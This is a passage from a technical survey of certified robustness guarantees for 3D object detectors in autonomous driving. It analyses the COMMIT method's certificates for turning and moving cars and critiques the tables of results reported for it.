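\text{turn:} \quad & \mathrm{IoU}(b(x_\alpha),\, \rho_\alpha b(x)) \ge a \quad \text{for } |\alpha| \le 20^\circ \\
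\text{shift:} \quad & \mathrm{IoU}(b(x_t),\, \tau_t b(x)) \ge a \quad \text{for } 0 \le t \le 5 \text{ m},
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\rho_\alpha$ adds $\alpha$ to the heading of a box and $\tau_t$ adds $t$ to its forward coordinate. These specifications need no label, only the size of the motion. To certify correctness, one replaces $b(x)$ with the true box before the motion. The $a + b - 1$ rule still applies because moving two boxes together doesn't change their IoU.

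The specification also has to state whether one object or the whole scene rotates. If the vehicle carrying the LiDAR turns by 20° instead, the center of a car 20 m ahead moves 6.8 m sideways in the sensor's coordinates, even though the car stays in the same place on the road. Yu and colleagues therefore distinguish the two kinds of rotation.

Motion and tampering can also occur together. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, define robustness for this case as

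$$d_{\text{out}}\bigl(f(x),\; g^{-1} \cdot f(g \cdot x')\bigr) \le \delta$$

for every motion $g$ and every $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Here $f$ is the model, $d_{\text{out}}$ is a distance between outputs, and $g^{-1}$ undoes the motion before the comparison. Without this step, even a perfect model would count as fragile, because its output moves. Comparing the outputs after the best possible alignment would be too lenient, since a model that turns its boxes at random would also pass.

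Undoing the motion also helps with intervals. If the car moves from 10 to 15 m away, an interval covering its raw positions must be at least 5 m wide, even for a perfect detector. Subtracting the known shift from each prediction leaves only the detector's error.

### Detectors that are equivariant by design

If a detector $f$ is exactly equivariant, undoing a rotation or shift $g$ in its output gives $g^{-1} \cdot f(g \cdot x') = f(x')$. An ordinary certificate for moved points therefore also covers every rotated or shifted copy of the perturbed scan. Schuchardt and colleagues show this in general and give conditions under which smoothing preserves equivariance.

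Center smoothing preserves equivariance to rotations of the whole scene, apart from ties and sampling error, because these rotations change neither the distribution of Gaussian noise with equal strength in all directions nor the IoU between two boxes. Taking the median of each coordinate preserves equivariance to shifts but not to rotations, because the result depends on the direction of the axes.

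Current designs guarantee less than this argument requires. Yu and colleagues use a finite set of angles, as does *Transformation-Equivariant 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. If the set is 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, exact equivariance at those angles doesn't prove equivariance for a turn of 20°. *RIDE* (2024) makes this criticism and proposes features that don't depend on the angle.

A physical limit is harder to remove. When a car turns relative to the LiDAR, the beams hit different parts of it, so the new scan isn't a rotated copy of the old one. The argument therefore fits a turning sensor fairly well but not a turning car. Yu and colleagues verify their object-level property only for an ideal case. Their design raised average precision on KITTI by 1.4 points, which is evidence of better accuracy but not a certificate. Certifying a detector for a turning car requires the scans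 the car actually produces at many angles, which Huang and colleagues use in simulation.

### From one scene to the next

A certificate usually doesn't cover even the next scan. If the vehicle approaches the example car at 10 m/s and the LiDAR scans ten times a second, the car is 1 m closer in each new scan. For 1,000 points on the car, the change has a norm of √1000 × 1 m = 31.6 m, almost 90 times the 0.36 m from the earlier examples.

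Certifying many labeled scenes supports a statistical claim about others. If 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen scenes have a certificate against the true box, then with 95% confidence at least 88% of similar scenes would also get one. But this doesn't show which ones, and a vehicle needs a way to check whether the box predicted for its current scene is reliable.

### Bounding the true pose from an image

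*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) proves correctness on a new image by using the target's exact shape instead of a label. Given the shape of a target such as runway markings or a road sign, the method computes a set of camera poses (three position coordinates and three angles relative to the target) that provably contains the true pose.

Before deployment, the method divides all plausible poses into a few thousand small boxes and works out which pixels the target could light up from any pose in each box. When a black-and-white image arrives, the method discards every box that couldn't have produced the lit pixels. It then uses the target's corners to narrow the remaining boxes. If a corner must lie within a certain group of pixels, only some poses in the box are possible, and a pose must satisfy the constraints from all corners at once.

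Ladner and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated landing images and 138 real images of a sign, and the set contained the true pose every time. For the best runway target, the set took up 0.16% of the volume of all poses considered, and the calculation took 2.8 seconds per image. For unprocessed images of the sign, the figures were 5.5% and 3.4 seconds.

Even these small volumes can leave wide ranges, because a pose has six dimensions. If the set shrinks by the same factor in each dimension, a volume of 0.16% still leaves 34% of each range. For distances from 50 to 350 m, that is about 100 m of uncertainty. The actual sets may be much narrower in some directions than others, and Ladner and colleagues report tighter results close to the target.

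The proof also assumes that the image shows one clearly visible target, that the number of wrong pixels stays below a limit, and that the noise does not erase any edge pixels. An attacker who covers part of the sign violates these assumptions.

The method's result could serve as a reference for a detector's boxes, although the method doesn't certify them itself. If the target's size is known, one can check that the predicted box covers the target at every pose in the set. That would prove, without a label, that the box contains the real object. Signs and runway markings suit this approach because they follow standards. Cars come in many shapes, so their geometry is uncertain. The method allows this, but more uncertainty makes the set larger. A license plate could be a suitable target, but it would only locate the end of the car it is mounted on.

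### Guarantees averaged over many inputs

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces the full certificate with a quick approval test, which saves computation but gives up the guarantee for each input. On average over future inputs, the test has at most a 5% chance of approving an input whose label an attacker has flipped. A label counts as flipped if it differs from the model's prediction on the clean input, so this limit doesn't cover wrong predictions that stay the same under attack.

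Setting up the test requires a few hundred unlabeled inputs, each with a full certificate. Only inputs that fail the certificate can lead to a false approval, so the method chooses a score threshold that few of them pass after the addition of noise. The smoothing bound then carries the limit over to perturbed inputs. For a norm of 0.14 and noise of 0.5, a limit of 5% under attack requires a rate of at most

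$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - 0.14/0.5\right) = 2.7\%$$

on clean inputs. With 500 calibration images, that allows at most 12 false candidates above the threshold. At a norm of 0.75, the required rate is 0.08%, and 500 images can't establish a rate below 1 in 501, or 0.2%. This would explain why the paper has no result for its standard method at that norm.

On ImageNet at a norm of 0.14, the test approved 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for the full certificate. It used 51 runs of the network per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of the 51 were for choosing the label. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%, but both this rate and the 5% limit are shares of all images, including rejected ones. As a share of approved images, the measured rate is 4.1% and the limit is 8.9%. The limit is also an average over classes and scenes, so the rate can be higher for rare classes or scenes.

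The experiments cover only image and text classifiers, but very little of the proof is specific to labels. It needs a valid certificate for each calibration input and a test with adjustable strictness. For a 3D detector, one could therefore replace "the label flips" with "the IoU with the clean box falls below 0.7" and use an overlap certificate for each calibration scan.

The same argument works with the true box. The full certificate runs only on calibration scans, so only those scans need labels. A vehicle could then approve new, unlabeled scans, with a limit on how often it approves one in which a perturbation has pushed the predicted box too far from the real car. Labeling 500 scans is a modest effort, but they must represent the scenes the vehicle will meet, and 500 consecutive LiDAR scans cover only 50 seconds of one drive.

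## How the guarantees fared together in tests on camera and LiDAR detectors

Most experiments so far have tested one guarantee at a time. COMMIT, a method by Huang and colleagues, certifies two of the four, existence and overlap, on the same detectors and the same kind of scene. In some of their tests, one detector scored 100% on existence and 0% on overlap, while another did the reverse.

COMMIT assumes one car ahead. An attacker chooses the car's rotation about its vertical axis, or its distance, within a given range. For every choice in that range, the detection criterion requires a confidence score of at least 0.8 for the car, and the overlap criterion requires a 3D IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. Both criteria apply after median smoothing of the detector's score and box parameters.

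The detection criterion uses the highest score of any box with the right class, wherever that box is. This is the weak "anywhere" version of existence with a class condition added.

### Splitting a large motion into small ones

The percentile lemma can't cover a large turn in one step. If the car turns 30°, a point 1.5 m from its axis moves 78 cm. For 1,000 such points, the change has a norm of about 25 m, which is 100 times a noise level of 0.25 m.

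COMMIT therefore divides the range into small cells. For turns between −30° and 30°, it uses 600 cells, each 0.1° wide. It runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies at one end of each cell and uses the lemma to cover the angles in between. Within a cell, the same 1,000 points move by only 2.6 mm each, and the norm falls to about 8 cm. For distances between 10 and 15 m, it uses 500 cells, each 1 cm wide.

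Pixel values and point coordinates have different units, so COMMIT gives each its own noise level, $\sigma_x$ for the image and $\sigma_p$ for the points. If the image changes by at most $M_x$ within a cell and the points by at most $M_p$, the ratio $\varepsilon/\sigma$ in the lemma becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{M_x^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{M_p^2}{\sigma_p^2}}.$$

This follows from dividing each input by its own noise level. The noise then has a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, so the lemma applies to the combined change. With $M_x$ = 0.1, $M_p$ = 0.08 m and noise of 0.25 for both, the ratio is 0.51, and the bounds are roughly the 30th and 70th percentiles. Huang and colleagues always set both noise levels to the same number in their experiments (0.25 in tests with turns and 0.5 in tests with changes in distance), so they didn't test whether different levels help.

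Huang and colleagues aim for 95% confidence that the bounds hold in all cells of a scene at once, so they divide the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of cells. But each box needs 14 limits per cell, and the pseudocode published with a 2024 version of their paper doesn't also divide by 14. Unless their program corrects for this, the union bound only guarantees that an overlap certificate has at most a 70% chance of being wrong. The correction would only lower the largest ratio that 1,000 runs can certify from about 2.35 to 2.26.

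### An assumption about the angles in between

$M_x$ and $M_p$ have to cover every position in a cell, but a simulator can produce only a finite number of images and scans. Huang and colleagues assume that in a small enough cell, the images or scans from any two positions of the car differ no more than those from the cell's two ends. They write that this is hard to prove, so they tested it by comparing random pairs of images from intervals 0.06° and 7 cm wide. The images agreed with the assumption. However, the cells for turns are 0.1° wide, wider than the tested intervals, and the test didn't include LiDAR scans.

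The assumption is more doubtful for LiDAR. When the car turns, a beam that barely hit its edge can miss it and hit a wall 5 m behind, which makes the beam's point jump by 5 m. With 1,000 runs and noise of 0.25 m, the lemma allows a norm of at most 0.59 m, so one such jump between the ends of a cell would prevent certification. If a beam briefly passes through a gap and then hits the car again, the scans at the two ends look alike, but the assumption is false.

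Several detectors nevertheless received certificates for the full 60° range in every scene. Either no beam jumped in this way, or the calculation of $M_p$ leaves such jumps out. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they compare two scans, and their notation gives every scan the same number of points. Their certificates therefore depend on an assumption that nobody has tested for LiDAR.

### A bound on 3D overlap with an uncertain heading

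For each cell, the percentiles give an interval for each of the seven box parameters. The exact check of 64 corner boxes requires a known heading, so Huang and colleagues derive a bound that also allows the heading to vary. The volume that the predicted box shares with the true box is smallest for the smallest allowed box, and the volume they cover together is largest for the largest. This gives

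$$\mathrm{IoU} \ge \frac{I_{\text{small}}}{V_{\text{true}} + V_{\text{large}} - I_{\text{large}}},$$

where $V$ is the volume of a box, and $I_{\text{small}}$ and $I_{\text{large}}$ are lower bounds on the volume that the smallest and the largest box share with the true box.

To compute $I_{\text{small}}$, COMMIT treats height and footprint separately. The smallest vertical overlap follows directly from the intervals for height and vertical position. For the footprint, the method works out where each of the four corners can be and draws the convex hull $H$, the smallest convex shape that contains all these places. Every possible footprint lies inside $H$, so the part of it outside the true footprint $F$ can't be larger than the part of $H$ outside $F$. The shared area is therefore at least

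$$l_{\min} w_{\min} - \mathrm{Area}(H \setminus F).$$

Multiplying this by the vertical overlap gives $I_{\text{small}}$, and the same steps with the largest dimensions give $I_{\text{large}}$.

The result is valid but loose. For the example car with the intervals from the section on overlap, the guaranteed IoU is 0.38, while the exact minimum for a known heading was 0.625. The smallest footprint covers 7.22 m², and 1.9 m² of its 9.9 m² hull lie outside the car. The shared area is therefore at least 7.22 − 1.9 = 5.32 m², although the real minimum is 6.3 m². Multiplying 5.32 m² by the vertical overlap of 1.35 m gives an $I_{\text{small}}$ of 7.18 m³. The largest box has a volume of 14.11 m³, and $I_{\text{large}}$ is 7.34 m³, so the guaranteed IoU is 7.18/(12 + 14.11 − 7.34) = 0.38.

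Most of the loss occurs because the hull extends past both ends of the car, while a single footprint can extend that far past only one end. Position errors therefore count twice. If the size and heading are exact, the IoU stays at 0.5 or higher for forward errors of up to 1.33 m, but COMMIT can certify this only up to 0.67 m.

An uncertain heading makes the hull even larger. If the heading can vary by 5° either way, the bound for the example car falls to 0.21. The method from the earlier section, which rotates the box back and subtracts the Jaccard distance for the rotation, guarantees 0.52 from the same intervals. So the same detector could fail a threshold of 0.5 with the hull formula and pass it with the earlier method.

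### Does the true box move with the car?

The overlap criterion needs a true box for every position of the car, but Huang and colleagues don't state whether this box moves with the car. Their pseudocode uses the same symbol for it in every cell.

In the tests that changed the car's distance, the true box must have moved with the car. One of the detectors kept an IoU of at least 0.5 in 80.6% of scenes while the car moved from 10 to 15 m away. If the true box had stayed at 10 m, a correct box for a 4 m long car at 15 m wouldn't have overlapped it.

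The results for turns are inconclusive because an IoU threshold of 0.5 is too low to show a difference. If the example car turns by 30°, its IoU with the unturned box is still 0.62. A detector that ignores the turn can therefore pass the rotation test even if the true box turns. The test mainly checks the box's position and size, and barely checks its heading.

### Results for a turning car

Huang and colleagues tested five detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator, using 62 scenes for each kind of motion. MonoCon uses only a camera, SECOND uses only LiDAR, and CLOCs, FocalsConv and MVX-Net use both. They first trained the detectors on noisy data so that smoothing would disturb them less.

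They also searched directly for the worst angle or distance, in steps ten times finer than the cells. An attack on an image has to search through thousands of pixel values, but this search varies only one number, so 6,000 angles cover the range well. When the smoothed detector has no certificate, the search helps show why. If the detector passes at every angle searched, the bound is probably too loose. If it fails at some angle, the detector itself is at fault, and no valid certificate is possible.

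The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the smoothed detector passed the search, followed by the percentage with a certificate.

| Detector | Score 0.8, up to 10° | IoU 0.5, up to 10° | Score 0.8, up to 30° | IoU 0.5, up to 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 80.6 / 75.8 | 82.3 / 0 | 80.6 / 75.8 | 3.2 / 0 |
| SECOND | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 54.8 / 0 |
| CLOCs | 88.7 / 88.7 | 100 / 100 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 98.4 / 53.2 |
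| FocalsConv | 100 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| MVX-Net | 100 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 93.5 / 99.7 | 100 / 0 |

For turns of up to 10°, COMMIT certifies overlap for SECOND in every scene but detection in none. A box that overlaps the car should also count as a detection, so the overlap criterion must accept boxes with scores below 0.8. A vehicle that discards such boxes wouldn't receive the certified box, so an overlap certificate is only useful if it applies the same score threshold as the vehicle.

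SECOND does fail at a score of 0.8, since the search found a bad angle in every scene. Smoothing contributed to the failure, because without smoothing SECOND kept its score above 0.8 in 19.4% of scenes.

FocalsConv shows the opposite pattern. Up to 10°, its IoU never fell below 0.5 in the search, so the overlap certificates are missing at those angles because the bound is loose. At 15°, the search brought the IoU below 0.5 in every scene, so the detector itself fails at that angle. But the IoU stayed above 0.3 in every scene even at 30°, so FocalsConv still finds the car but places or sizes its box badly.

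Huang and colleagues also report certificates at other thresholds for four of the detectors. The next table gives the certified percentages for turns of up to 10°.

| Detector | Score 0.5 | Score 0.8 | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 95.2 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SECOND | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| CLOCs | 100 | 88.7 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| FocalsConv | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

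At a score threshold of 0.5 and an IoU threshold of 0.3, SECOND and FocalsConv both reach 100% on both criteria, so the contrast between them was mostly a result of the choice of thresholds. At an IoU threshold of 0.8, no detector has any certificates, although smoothed SECOND passed the search at that threshold in every scene.

CLOCs is the only detector with certificates for both criteria at the original thresholds. Up to 10°, all 62 scenes have an overlap certificate and 55 also have one for detection. At 30°, 33 scenes have an overlap certificate and 31 (50%) have one for detection. Huang and colleagues don't report how many have both at 30°, which could be anywhere from 2 to 31. The drop in detection is real, because the search also gives 50%, but most of the drop in overlap comes from the bound.

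Smoothing itself can cause such a drop. For turns of up to 20°, CLOCs kept its score above 0.8 in every scene without smoothing, but in only 50% of scenes with it. At 30°, the original detector did so in 3.2% of scenes and the smoothed one in 50%.

Huang and colleagues summarize the rotation results as certified detection in all scenes and certified overlap in 53.23%. These are the best results for each guarantee, but the first is from FocalsConv and the second from CLOCs, so a vehicle that runs one detector can't have both. They also conclude that detectors with two sensors are more robust than those with one, but this depends on the range of rotation. For turns of up to 20°, the single-sensor detector SECOND has overlap certificates in all scenes, while CLOCs, which contains SECOND as a component, has them in 69.4%. At 25°, SECOND falls to 0% and CLOCs is at 67.7%.

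The table's certified detection rate of 99.71% for MVX-Net at 30° must be wrong. It is higher than the 93.55% from the search, and it isn't a possible share of 62 scenes, because 61 scenes make 98.39% and 62 make 100%.

### Results for a changing distance

The gap between the search and the certificates is often larger for changes in distance. The format is the same as in the first table.

| Detector | Score 0.8, 10–11 m | IoU 0.5, 10–11 m | Score 0.8, 10–15 m | IoU 0.5, 10–15 m |
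|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 66.1 / 64.5 | 77.4 / 41.9 | 27.4 / 27.4 | 1.6 / 0 |
| SECOND | 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 80.6 / 0 |
| CLOCs | 93.5 / 67.7 | 100 / 79.0 | 83.9 / 61.3 | 80.6 / 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | 96.8 / 54.8 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 8.1 / 0 |
| MVX-Net | 100 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 95.2 / 85.5 | 100 / 0 |

FocalsConv does lose the car as it gets farther away. Over the full range, its score stayed above even 0.2 in only 8.1% of scenes. Over a shorter range, though, the certificates understate how well it detects the car. When the range grows from 10–11 m to 10–12 m, certified detection falls from 54.8% to 4.8%, while the detection rate found by the search stays at 96.8%.

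MVX-Net is the clearest case of a weak proof. In all ten tests of overlap (five ranges of angles and five of distances), its smoothed version passed the search in every scene but received no certificate. The convex hull may be responsible, but the detector's percentiles may also be far apart. This could happen if the detector mistakes the car's front for its back in enough noisy runs. The hull around the example car would then be so large that the bound on the shared area would fall to zero.

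CLOCs is again the only detector with certificates for both criteria over the full range. It has certificates for detection in 38 scenes and for overlap in 30, so between 6 and 30 scenes have both.

The rotation and distance results are hard to compare because the distance tests used twice as much noise. When Huang and colleagues repeated the rotation tests at the higher noise level, SECOND's certified overlap for turns of up to 10° fell from 100% to 0%, although it passed the search in every scene at both levels. Its zeros in the distance table may therefore be due to the noise rather than the distance. For CLOCs, the higher noise raised certified detection at 30° from 50.0% to 79.0% and certified overlap at 25° from 67.7% to 91.9%. Ranking detectors at a single noise level can thus be misleading, and it would be fairer to choose the best level for each detector using separate scenes.

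SECOND's perfect overlap result also needs confirmation. In their main table, Huang and colleagues list its certified overlap for turns of up to 10° as 100% on all 62 scenes, but in a comparison of cell sizes on 15 of those scenes, they list it as 0%, even at an IoU of 0.3. The comparison may have used the higher noise level, but they don't mention this.

### From the simulator to the road

The simulated scenes are much easier than real traffic. All five detectors reach an average precision of 100% on them, but on KITTI's real road scenes of moderate difficulty, MVX-Net reaches 85.9% and MonoCon only 19.0%. Huang and colleagues also trained and tested the detectors in the same simulated town. The 62 scenes come from 15 places in that town, with changes to the car's color, the buildings and the pedestrians, so they vary less than 62 separate places would.

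The tested distances are short as well. Huang and colleagues stopped at 15 m because the detectors' performance dropped sharply there. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², a vehicle needs 15 m to stop from 43 km/h. A certificate for city driving at 50 km/h would have to cover longer distances.

They call the extension to several objects straightforward, because they could assign boxes to slots as Chiang and colleagues do. The proof would still hold, but the results would depend heavily on how well the slots separate the cars.

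The papers also disagree about computing time. One rotation certificate takes 600,000 noisy runs per scene, but these can be done before deployment, and Huang and colleagues describe the smoothed detector as efficient after that. At 1,000 runs per scan and ten scans a second, however, the detector still needs 10,000 runs a second, and Lébé and colleagues consider median smoothing hard to deploy where detection has to be fast.

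Real LiDAR data pose a more basic problem for certificates about motion. COMMIT needs scans of the same scene with the car at hundreds of different angles, which a simulator can supply but a drive through traffic can't. One could record a car on a turntable or edit real scans so that the car turns, but edited scans would require a proof, or at least good evidence, that they match what the sensor would have measured. Certificates for small movements of points need only the recorded scan.

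A limited search found no later work that certifies 3D boxes on real LiDAR data or for several objects at once. Newer certificates for point clouds still concern labels. For example, *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) splits a cloud into parts by spatial frequency, classifies each part and takes a majority vote, which gives a certified label for a single object. *MMCert* (2024) covers models that combine several kinds of input and claims to be the first certified defense for them, which overlaps with Huang and colleagues' claim for COMMIT, but its listed contributions don't include a guarantee for bounding boxes.
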